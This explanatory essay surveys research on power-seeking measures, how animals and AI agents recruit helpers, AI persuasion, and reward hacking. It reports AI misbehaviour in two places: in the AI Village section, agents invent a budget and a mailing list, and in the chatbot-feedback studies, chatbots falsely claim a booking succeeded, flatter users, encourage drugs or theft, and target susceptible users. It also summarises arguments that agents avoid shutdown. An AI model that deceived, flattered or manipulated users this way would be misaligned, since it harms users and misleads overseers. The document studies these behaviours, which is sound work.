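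These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the highest POWER. They therefore prove what holds for most distributions. Starting from any distribution, they swap the rewards between states in every possible way and count the results. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of every future reachable from another, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of the swapped versions as it has less. Because shutdown leads nowhere else, most reward functions in environments like this one make it better for the agent to keep running.

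*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this argument to agents that do not choose optimally. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player either dies to a ghost or survives and gets a cherry or an apple. If death has the highest value of the three, swapping its value with that of either fruit makes survival better, so each case that favors death has two counterparts that favor survival. Similar reasoning applies to any method of choosing that a change of settings can redirect from death to fruit, including some that learn by trial and error. It doesn't apply to a program that chooses death whatever its settings.

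### How much depends on the assumed goals

The assumed distribution over goals is called a prior, and critics argue that these results depend mostly on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER there is 0.99 under the same random rewards, and most reward functions would make it best to go there. Developers could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would value all of these states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, and the argument that most agents would avoid shutdown fails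 too.

Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards reveals much about a trained agent. A person who could help an old lady across the road could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Each crime added to the list increases the share of swapped values that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one. This is a good objection to using POWER to predict what agents will do, though POWER could still measure what they are able to do. Dreamland is a problem for the measure itself, because the score of 0.99 comes entirely from treating 99 nearly identical states as 99 separate chances of a high reward.

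Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for results that require fewer assumptions. Each position lets an agent bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first. Being alive usually offers more than being dead in this sense, since a living agent could do nothing and get much the same result as if it were dead.

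Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first position and rule the disaster out. An agent that wants just one of the ten outcomes should choose the second, because the first would give it only an 11% chance. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney adds that this problem matters less for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, which would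 be useful for almost any goal.

A measure of power that assumes nothing about an agent's goals must therefore either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict reliably which position agents will choose. Empowerment needs no prior and gives every position a number, so it cannot be a reliable predictor. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives an order for Markov decision processes that also needs no prior but leaves some pairs unranked. Write F(x) for the set of all futures an agent can produce from x, with each future recorded as the share of discounted time spent in each state taking each action. Then x is at least as powerful as x′ when

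F(x) ⊇ F(x′),

or, equivalently, when the agent can do at least as well from x as from x′ whatever it values. This is called a dominance order. It does not rank a rich person who can't leave the house against a poor one who can travel, because each can do things that the other can't. POWER and empowerment turn the set of futures into a single number. According to Oberman, all measures of this kind agree wherever the dominance order ranks two positions and can disagree only where it doesn't.

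The order, taken strictly, is most useful for comparing the same state under different conditions, because futures that begin in different states already differ at the first moment. Oberman uses it this way, as the basis for measuring what a person who relies on an advisor can still guarantee.

### Control that serves a person's goals

Another way to avoid an arbitrary prior is to consider the goals a particular person might have. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) start from a measure of power that combines into one score how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. They then prove that empowerment sets an upper limit on this kind of power. For example, someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits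 of empowerment, because they must be able to select among four outcomes.

High empowerment does not guarantee that an agent can reach its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the person's four goals. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would give them the useless switches. Dreamland has the same defect, because its many states make no difference to anything that matters.

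Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. It lies between the other two quantities and can also mislead. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each choice produces the other outcome, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much, but the person never gets what they want.

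These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, compared with the 2% expected from picking states at random, so empowerment was a fair guide there. However, every outcome in these environments was one of the person's possible goals and no wires were crossed, which makes agreement more likely than in many real settings.

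### When several agents share a world

When one agent gains control, another can lose it. In the block world, a flyer that clears away earth removes the steps a climber would use. But a staircase helps any agent that arrives later with a body like its builder's. Tarsney gives an example in which nobody loses control. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they will accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. They lose this power once they want different things and stop giving way.

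In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend empowerment to agents that affect one another. They treat the other agents' actions as noise that lowers the capacity of each agent's channel. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the effects of actions as linear.

In their simplest experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two simulated pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and each acted to increase its empowerment over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum back. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could get upright, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. Shah and colleagues then made one agent maximize the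 other's empowerment instead of its own. The helped agent got its pendulum upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it had failed when both agents acted for themselves.

They also simulated a flock of 125 agents with a built-in tendency to line up with their neighbours. With only this tendency, the agents settled on a common direction and lost most of their control over their own headings. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues made one agent the leader and had all the others maximize its empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the flow, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

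## How do agents get others to act for them?

In Shah and colleagues' flock, the other agents served the leader because someone had programmed them to. Outside a simulation, an agent that needs help has to find another that can help and has a reason to. The greater honeyguide, a small brown bird found across much of Africa south of the Sahara, gets help from people. It eats beeswax and keeps track of the bees' nests in its home range. But many nests are in crevices high in trees, and angry bees can sting a honeyguide to death.

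### A bird that leads people to honey

A honeyguide cannot open a bees' nest itself, but it can get the wax inside whenever a honey-hunter is close enough to hear it. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) describes how this works with the Yao of northern Mozambique. The bird chatters to attract people's attention and flies from tree to tree towards the nest, sometimes for over a kilometre. The Yao hoist a flaming bundle of twigs and leaves into the tree to smoke the bees out, usually fell the whole tree, and take the honey. The honeyguide waits and then eats the wax they leave.

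The birds are good guides. Hunters found at least one nest on 73 of the 97 hunts that a bird led, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, and honeyguides helped with nearly three-quarters of the 149 nests that the Yao found during the study. Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016) reports that, over 58 journeys, the direction in which the bird first set off was on average 1.7 degrees away from the true direction of the nest. Errors to the left and right cancel out in this average, so individual flights may have been further off, but overall the birds did not veer to one side.

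People also recruit the birds. A Yao hunter who wants a guide makes a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg, 2016) tested whether honeyguides respond to this call in particular or to any sound of similar loudness. Spottiswoode and two Yao hunters made 72 searches of 15 minutes each, 24 with each type of recording, while a portable speaker played the recording every seven seconds.

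| Recording | A honeyguide guided them | They found a nest this way |
|---|---|---|
| "Brrr-hm" | 16 of 24 (67%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Human words, such as "honeyguide" or the speaker's name | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| A ring-necked dove | 8 of 24 (33%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

The call at least doubled the chance of getting a guide and more than tripled the chance of finding a nest. It may also keep a bird guiding. Once a bird had joined, 13 of 16 searches with the call led to a nest, compared with 8 of 14 with the other sounds. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but *Why Evolution Is True* also reports that birds stopped guiding when one of the other sounds interrupted the call.

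Most people walking through the bush are no use to a honeyguide, but the hunters' call identifies those who have come for honey. An intermediary who signals a shared interest in this way has to meet few other conditions. The hunter must already want what is in the nest, have fire and an axe, and leave something for the bird to eat, even grudgingly. Yao hunters reward the bird with chunks of wax on beds of leaves, but the Hadza of Tanzania bury or burn much of the wax because they believe that a hungry bird will lead more hunts. Honeyguides still lead them, and one research team estimates that these hunts provide 8 to 10% of the Hadza diet.

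The call that honeyguides answer depends on local custom. Spottiswoode and Wood's *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023) tested birds in Tanzania and Mozambique with the same set of recordings. Birds in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the local Hadza call as when they heard the Yao one, according to BirdGuides' *Honeyguides lead people to honey, study finds*. Birds in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to cooperate when they heard the Yao call. Calls also differ between villages. Mongabay's *Honeyguide birds learn local human dialects* (2026) describes recordings of 131 hunters from 13 villages, whose calls differed more the farther apart their communities were. Hunters who move to another village adopt the call that its birds already answer.

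Following a guide also takes some trust, because honeyguides occasionally lead people to snakes or other animals. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) includes sound recordings of two such trips. Near the end of both, the bird switched from its chatter to an "indication" call, as birds did on 17 of 20 recorded trips to bees. A hunter who hears the switch therefore can't be sure what is ahead. Following is still worthwhile because about three-quarters of bird-led hunts end at a bees' nest.

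The bird can do all this without understanding what its partner is thinking. Spottiswoode believes natural selection probably shaped the partnership over hundreds of thousands of years. The local differences suggest that each bird also learns which call to answer, though not from its parents, since honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

### Moving a helper into place

Apes sometimes get help by taking hold of the helper. *Gorillas' knowledge of conspecifics' affordances* (Prieur and Pika, 2020) describes a scale of how much control an animal has over another that it uses as a "social tool". The less force the animal uses, the more its helper has to contribute. At one end of the scale, the animal handles its helper like an object. Further along, it starts a movement that the helper has to finish, or hands over a tool for the helper to use. At the far end, it only signals, for instance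 by pointing at food.

Prieur and Pika watched gorillas in a Dutch zoo, where wire mesh kept them off the trees but one oak had a branch of fresh leaves 2.5 metres above the ground. An adult female, Gyasi, grabbed a juvenile called Chama, dragged her under the branch, stood on her back and jumped. Chama struggled and tried to bite. Gyasi then ate leaves for about 20 minutes and shared none of them. Later that day, when the only gorilla close by was an infant too small to stand on, she dragged a log under the branch and climbed on that instead. Both Chama and the log gave her something sturdy to stand on at the right height. Force of this kind works only on a weaker animal, and even then it can fail. The day before, an adolescent had put one foot on the infant's shoulder, but the infant had pushed her away.

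Sometimes an agent relies on its helper's own movements. Prieur and Pika describe earlier work on three female Japanese macaques that had learned to get an apple out of a pipe with a stick. The macaques later used their infants to get the apple, pulling them out of the pipe once the infants had grasped it. One mother pushed her infants in as if they were sticks. The infants had to grasp the apple, which they presumably wanted for themselves, but they did not have to know or share their mothers' plans.

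An animal cannot force a much stronger one to open a door. The psychologist Gómez studied a young gorilla, raised by people, who took people by the hand and led them to where she wanted them. She also moved their hands to things she wanted them to work, such as the latch of a closed door. *The emergence of intentional communication as a problem-solving strategy in the gorilla* (1990) starts with Köhler's chimpanzee, who used people as something to climb on. The gorilla instead needed someone to work the latch, so her helper had to guess what she wanted, know how to do it and be willing.

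Not every young ape moves a caregiver's hand into a reaching position. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* (Gillespie-Lynch, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) compared videos of a chimpanzee, a bonobo and a human child, all in about their second year, and only the chimpanzee did this. Because the study had one individual of each species, the difference could be due to personality or upbringing.

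### Asking

Human toddlers also get a lot done through adults. In *Growing Communicators*, Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026) studied hour-long home videos of 47 children aged 13 to 23 months. The children started an average of 55 exchanges an hour by reaching, pointing, or giving or holding out an object, and 40% of all the exchanges were requests for an object or an action. Adults responded appropriately to 98% of the children's approaches, but this figure counts "no" as an appropriate response. These toddlers could nearly always get an adult's attention, but they may have got what they wanted less often.

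Asking someone for help takes less strength than dragging them, but it requires more of the helper, who has to notice the request, understand it and want to comply. Toddlers can rely on their caregivers' willingness because caregivers already want to look after them, but they still need some skill to get noticed and understood. Researchers have studied whether apes have this skill too.

Gretscher, Tempelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, tested 24 infants aged about 20 months and 32 apes in similar setups. A transparent barrier kept each participant from two containers, one of which held a reward (wooden blocks for a noisy toy for the infants, food for the apes). A solid screen divided the area behind the barrier, and an adult sat on one side of it, facing either towards or away from the participant. The difficult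 case was when the adult and the reward were on opposite sides of the screen. Infants often stood in front of the adult and pointed towards the distant reward. Apes either stayed where the adult could see them and pointed at the adult, or went over to the reward and pointed at it where the adult could not see them. When they pointed at a distant reward, only the infants took account of whether the adult was facing them.

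An agent that relies on a helper also benefits from knowing what the helper doesn't know. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, hid food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. The human partner who would lift the cup could see the hiding through a window in some trials, but a barrier blocked the view in others. Before choosing, the partner waited ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. The three bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen the hiding. Their odds of pointing were 0.29 times as high when the partner had seen it.

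Townrow and Krupenye conclude that bonobos can represent another individual's ignorance in some form and act on it. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos may instead have learned when pointing gets them food. Practice trials had taught them that a partner who saw the food being hidden would hand it over even if they didn't point. Without pointing, a partner who hadn't seen it hidden would find it only about a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during their tests, but this doesn't rule out habits the animals had formed earlier. A study of three bonobos with long experience of people can't settle the question. Tauzin and colleagues gave apes a task with no chance to practise and found that the apes did not adjust their pointing to what a partner knew. *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points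 to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs* reports that 18-month-old children did.

As with the crows and their stones, the agent gets the food whichever explanation is right. It can get a familiar helper to act by repeating what has worked before, but understanding what the helper knows becomes more useful when the helper or the task is new.

### Invitations and job offers from software

Language-model agents have an advantage over apes because they can explain in words what they want. In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, several agents work on a shared goal for two hours a day. Each has its own computer and internet access, and people can talk to them in a group chat. In spring 2025, the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They could type, click and send messages, but they had no voice, body or money.

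AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a search for a venue by a group of AI agents. In 26 days, three of the agents sent eight emails between them to possible venues. One venue cost $7,500, and OpenAI's model o3 had made up the budget that the agents were relying on. Another agent, Claude Opus 4, decided it had to phone a library but had no way to make a call. A visitor to the chat offered to call, then pointed out that the agents could book online. The organizers eventually told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

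Model o3 claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist. The agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. One agent finally tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

A public appeal worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced the event on Twitter, made a sign-up form and repaired it after someone reported that it was broken. The organizers provided a person to livestream the event but told the agents to find someone to run it in person. Sonnet posted a request, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to the park, where Schiavo read out the story and they voted on how it should continue. AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which a language model summarized, gives attendance as about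 25 and lists only eight sign-ups two days before the event.

During the event, Opus tried to order cheese pizza for the group. A few minutes later, a running group nearby, which knew nothing about the order, brought over three cheese pizzas it had left over. Someone who saw only the attempted order and the delivery would have credited Opus with the pizza. Working out what an agent caused requires asking what would have happened without it. An audience for this story would very likely not have gathered in the park without the agents, and might not have without the organizers either.

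These models date from the first half of 2025, so their lapses are a poor guide to what newer agents can do. But they needed people to go places and speak for them because of the tools they had, and a more capable model with the same tools would need the same help.

Agents can also pay people to act for them, which lets them recruit people who have no interest in their goals. In 2026, an AI agent ran the hiring for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco set up by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI systems run businesses. A shop assistant there only had to want the wages and believe that they would arrive. But paying workers requires money and a legally recognized employer, and people had to supply both. Later, after people prompted it to consider the matter, the agent recommended dismissing a worker. Its advice may have influenced the result, but people reviewed it, made the final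 decision and carried it out.

RentAHuman is a website on which software agents can offer people money to do tasks for them. Researchers examined 303 of these offers, called "bounties", and found that 99, about a third, were submitted by a program instead of through the site's form. We can't infer from this how many offers AI agents decided to make, because a person can write a short script that posts the same offer every morning, and an agent that controls a web browser can fill in the form. The figure does show that some people have already automated asking strangers for help, though an offer achieves nothing until someone accepts it and does the work.

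### How much a message changes what people do

Stories about successful requests don't show how much influence the requests had. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure in *Performative Power*, which they designed for companies that run digital platforms. Let F be the set of actions open to the platform, and U the people who use it. Write z(u) for what person u does now, and z_f(u) for what that person would do if the platform took action f. Its performative power is

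P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U, E is an average over chance, and dist is a chosen measure of how different two behaviours are. In words, it is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the platform could cause with one of its actions.

We can treat the fixed arm from the first example as a platform with one user. Suppose the helper stays put when the bell is silent and moves the object 90% of the time when it rings. If the distance between moving and staying put is 1, the arm's performative power over the helper is 0.9. Now suppose ten people can hear the bell but the other nine always ignore it. Performative power is an average over users, so it falls to 0.09, although the object is just as likely to move. The measure suits a company that wants to shift a whole market, but an agent that needs only one willing person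 can have a lot of influence over its goal even when its average effect on people is tiny.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of search engines in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. Comparing clicks on the original and rearranged pages showed how much of a result's traffic came from its position rather than its content. Google's top result lost roughly four in ten of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place.

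A search engine can get people to open a page without persuading them. They already want to click on something, and most start at the top out of habit, so they are more likely to open a page that is ranked first. This influence is limited, because the ranking gives them no reason to believe or buy what they find there.

An agent can try to persuade people by giving them a reason to act. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. When the researchers combined the methods that had made models most persuasive, a conversation moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About a month after some of the conversations, between 36% and 42%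 of the original effect remained. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and these were more often false than the claims of less persuasive models. A system trained on its users' approval may also learn to tell people what they like to hear, whether or not it is true.

Views about candidates in a well-known contest are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points.

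In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model talk with more than 2,000 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the setting helped. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid to read and answer what the model wrote, while most people who receive an unwanted political message ignore it. The trials also measured mainly what people said they believed or intended, and a 10-point shift in a stated view does not mean that 10% more people will vote, hand over money or unlock a door. But one conversation with a stranger is also a weak test of how much an advisor can influence someone who consults it every day and increasingly relies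 on it.

Persuasion requires the listener's attention and some willingness to change their mind, and its effect has to last until they act. If the effect on their views fades by more than half in a month, a request they can carry out at once is more promising than a request to act next year.

### What the helpers brought with them

The helpers in these cases did much of the work for reasons of their own, which limits what an agent with few actions can achieve through other people. Honey-hunters follow a honeyguide because they want honey, and the bird could not recruit them to dig up termites. Caregivers want to look after children. The people in Dolores Park had chosen to spend an evening at an event organized by AI agents, and many were probably curious to see what would happen.

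The comparisons also show how much happens without the agent's signal. In the playback experiment, searchers found a nest with a bird's help 17% of the time when the speaker played the wrong sounds and 54% of the time when it played the right call, so the call accounted for 37 of the 54 percentage points. No one has made such a comparison for the AI Village or Andon Market, which would require running the event or the shop again without the agent or without the human support. People chose to set up both projects, supplied what the agents lacked and stepped in when they got stuck. In the Village, they decided to use a park, provided the livestream, advised on broken links and repeatedly made corrections about the mailing list. The event shows what the agents could do with that support, which is far more than most strangers would offer a program that emailed them.

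An agent can still have influence when its helpers act for their own reasons. Someone who searches for shoes has already decided to click on a shop, and the ranking affects which one. The agent influences people by choosing among the things they are willing to do, which can be a wide choice. Money widens it further, since people will do many dull tasks for a fair wage. An agent with money can also pay for some of the support that organizers supplied free in the early experiments.

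An agent that sends messages can also look for a helper who is already willing instead of persuading one who is not. Suppose that each person it asks has a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people agrees is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 people and over 99% for 500. A honeyguide can lead only one party at a time, and Gómez's gorilla could take only the hands within her reach. A program can write to 500 people in minutes. Sonnet found its host in much this way, by posting a request that many people could see and waiting for one of them to answer.

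This calculation assumes that each person's response is independent of the others. If every message fails for the same reason, perhaps because the request is illegal or a spam filter catches it, the 500th has no better chance than the first. Asking more people also doesn't help when a task needs a particular person, such as the owner of a building or the holder of a password. And if a task needs ten different people to agree, each with a 50% chance, the agent will get all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

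## When does training teach a system to change its situation instead of doing its task?

In games of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues' simulated agents learned to lock the ramps before building a shelter because this helped them win, though nobody had told them to do it. Training can also teach a system to change its surroundings in ways its designers do not want, and those surroundings may include the people who use it.

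### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that people train or judge a system by, without doing what they meant the measure to capture. A student who wants a good mark in chemistry without learning any can copy a neighbour's answers. The mark then no longer reflects what the student knows. The student can also talk the teacher into setting an easier exam. In that case the answers are the student's own and the marking is fair, but the exam has changed.

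AI systems can either falsify their score or reshape their situation. A language model asked to write a program that passes certain tests can falsify its score by writing one that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that recommends articles and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by learning more about its readers' tastes, or by changing its readership until clicks are easier to predict. Changing the readership is a form of reshaping, because the same simple actions then earn a higher score.

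Suppose a reader clicks equally often on articles about four topics. Even a recommender that knows this reader's taste perfectly can predict the topic of the next click only 25% of the time. Suppose that pushing crime stories lowers its accuracy to 10% for the first 20 clicks, but that the reader then clicks on crime 70% of the time. Over 26 clicks, fitting the reader's taste gives slightly more correct predictions on average, 6.5 against 6.2. Over 27 or more clicks, shifting the taste gives more, and over 100 clicks it gives 58 against 25.

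Training favours changing the situation only if the system's outputs affect its later inputs and training credits the system for later results. The recommender meets the first condition if what people read today affects what they click on tomorrow. Whether it meets the second depends on how its engineers score it. If they score each prediction separately, pushing crime stories only makes it less accurate. If they score it on a month's clicks, it has a control incentive over the reader's taste, meaning that influencing that taste would help it reach its objective.

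Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's incoming data that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash. It can also harm people without helping the system's score. In one of their examples, a model predicted that patients with asthma were at lower risk from pneumonia, but these patients had done well because they received more aggressive care. If doctors responded to the prediction by treating them less aggressively, the model would change its own future data and its predictions would get worse.

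### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

A common way to keep a system from pursuing an incentive to change its situation is to train it only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" if the system then learns as though the incentive did not exist, and they built two very simple tests of whether it stays hidden.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. In any single round, the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the first number makes the second exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number every round, and zero for the second, raises the first loss from 1 to about 1.25 but eliminates the second, so the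 total falls to about 1.25. An ordinary learner reduces only its current error, so it doesn't learn to do this and passes the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. A learner whose lever guess happens to be above 0.5 has an easier second number to guess, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. Each learner still learns only from its current error, but the outer loop compares learners after their earlier guesses have taken effect. With this loop and a large population, learners often failed the test.

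In the other test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −½, but an agent with a discount rate of zero should defect, because defecting always scores more in the current round. Agents trained without the outer loop defected, but many trained with it cooperated.

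Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, before their cooperation could benefit them. The likely reason is that an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is collecting the point it earned then, and the outer loop copies it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, made a similar mistake without an outer loop. Its estimates came mostly from rounds in which the agent repeated its previous move, and cooperating twice in a row earns more reward than defecting twice in a row. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The condition about credit is therefore easier to meet than it seems, because training can reward a system for the effects of earlier actions even when its designers have set the discount rate to zero.

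Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which they call context swapping, was to move the learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This brought both tests back to nearly normal, although agents in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in their more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Some change in the readers was therefore inevitable, and the experiment tested whether the outer loop would add to it. Recommenders trained with the loop became accurate sooner, changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders at the same level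 of accuracy, they caused more change when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below. Only fairly capable recommenders seem to have learned to benefit from changing their readers.

### Making people easier to please

Many companies want their recommenders to look ahead, because long-term use of a service is worth more to them than the next click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how such recommenders could change users' tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone at about 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users' tastes gradually moved towards whatever they expected to see more of.

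Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step and another to maximize it over the long run. They scored the items people chose against three sets of tastes: those people had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The last set approximates how tastes might drift without a recommender's influence.

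| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting people's tastes into one region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, the items they chose there had no value. The engagement was real in the sense that people with the new tastes did like the items, so the recommender reshaped people without falsifying its score. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. A system can therefore still change people as a by-product after the incentive to do so is removed.

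The penalized version was also rewarded for items that people would have liked with their starting tastes or after random recommendations. It produced 30% less engagement but kept tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. This approach can also hinder changes in taste that people have good reasons to make, and Carroll and colleagues do not want a recommender designed to keep tastes the same.

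A company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from recorded choices and forecast how they would change. A penalized recommender trained entirely on these forecasts did almost as well, scoring a total of 15.5 instead of 16.1 on the three measures. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-run recommender's total, at 8.9 instead of 6.3, but still ranked the penalized one higher.

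### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Language models that talk with people can influence them more directly than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of a model and trained it on the ratings, until the ratings stopped improving. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost every setting before this training began.

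In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, which is falsification. It also sometimes learned to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This is reshaping, because a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to be disappointed.

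Williams and colleagues tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. A judge can easily recognize a false claim that a flight is booked, and the user will eventually discover it, but a remark about the weather that discourages booking could be ordinary good advice.

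Reshaping is clearest in a setting where users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This setting met both conditions for learning to reshape, because the chatbot's first message affected what the user did and training credited that message for the rating that followed. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

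In their other two settings, each conversation ended after a single reply. The chatbot learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement, and to agree strongly with their political opinions, however extreme. A real person might well act on such encouragement, but the conversation ended before any change in the user could affect the score. Training therefore rewarded flattery, which earns a higher rating than the advice deserves.

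Because not everyone rewards flattery, Williams and colleagues repeated the drugs-and-theft setting with a group in which most users rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such targeting is hard to notice from averages. Performative power, for example, would be close to zero for a system that behaves normally with 98% of its users. The targeted chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the chatbots' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

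### How a rare habit spreads

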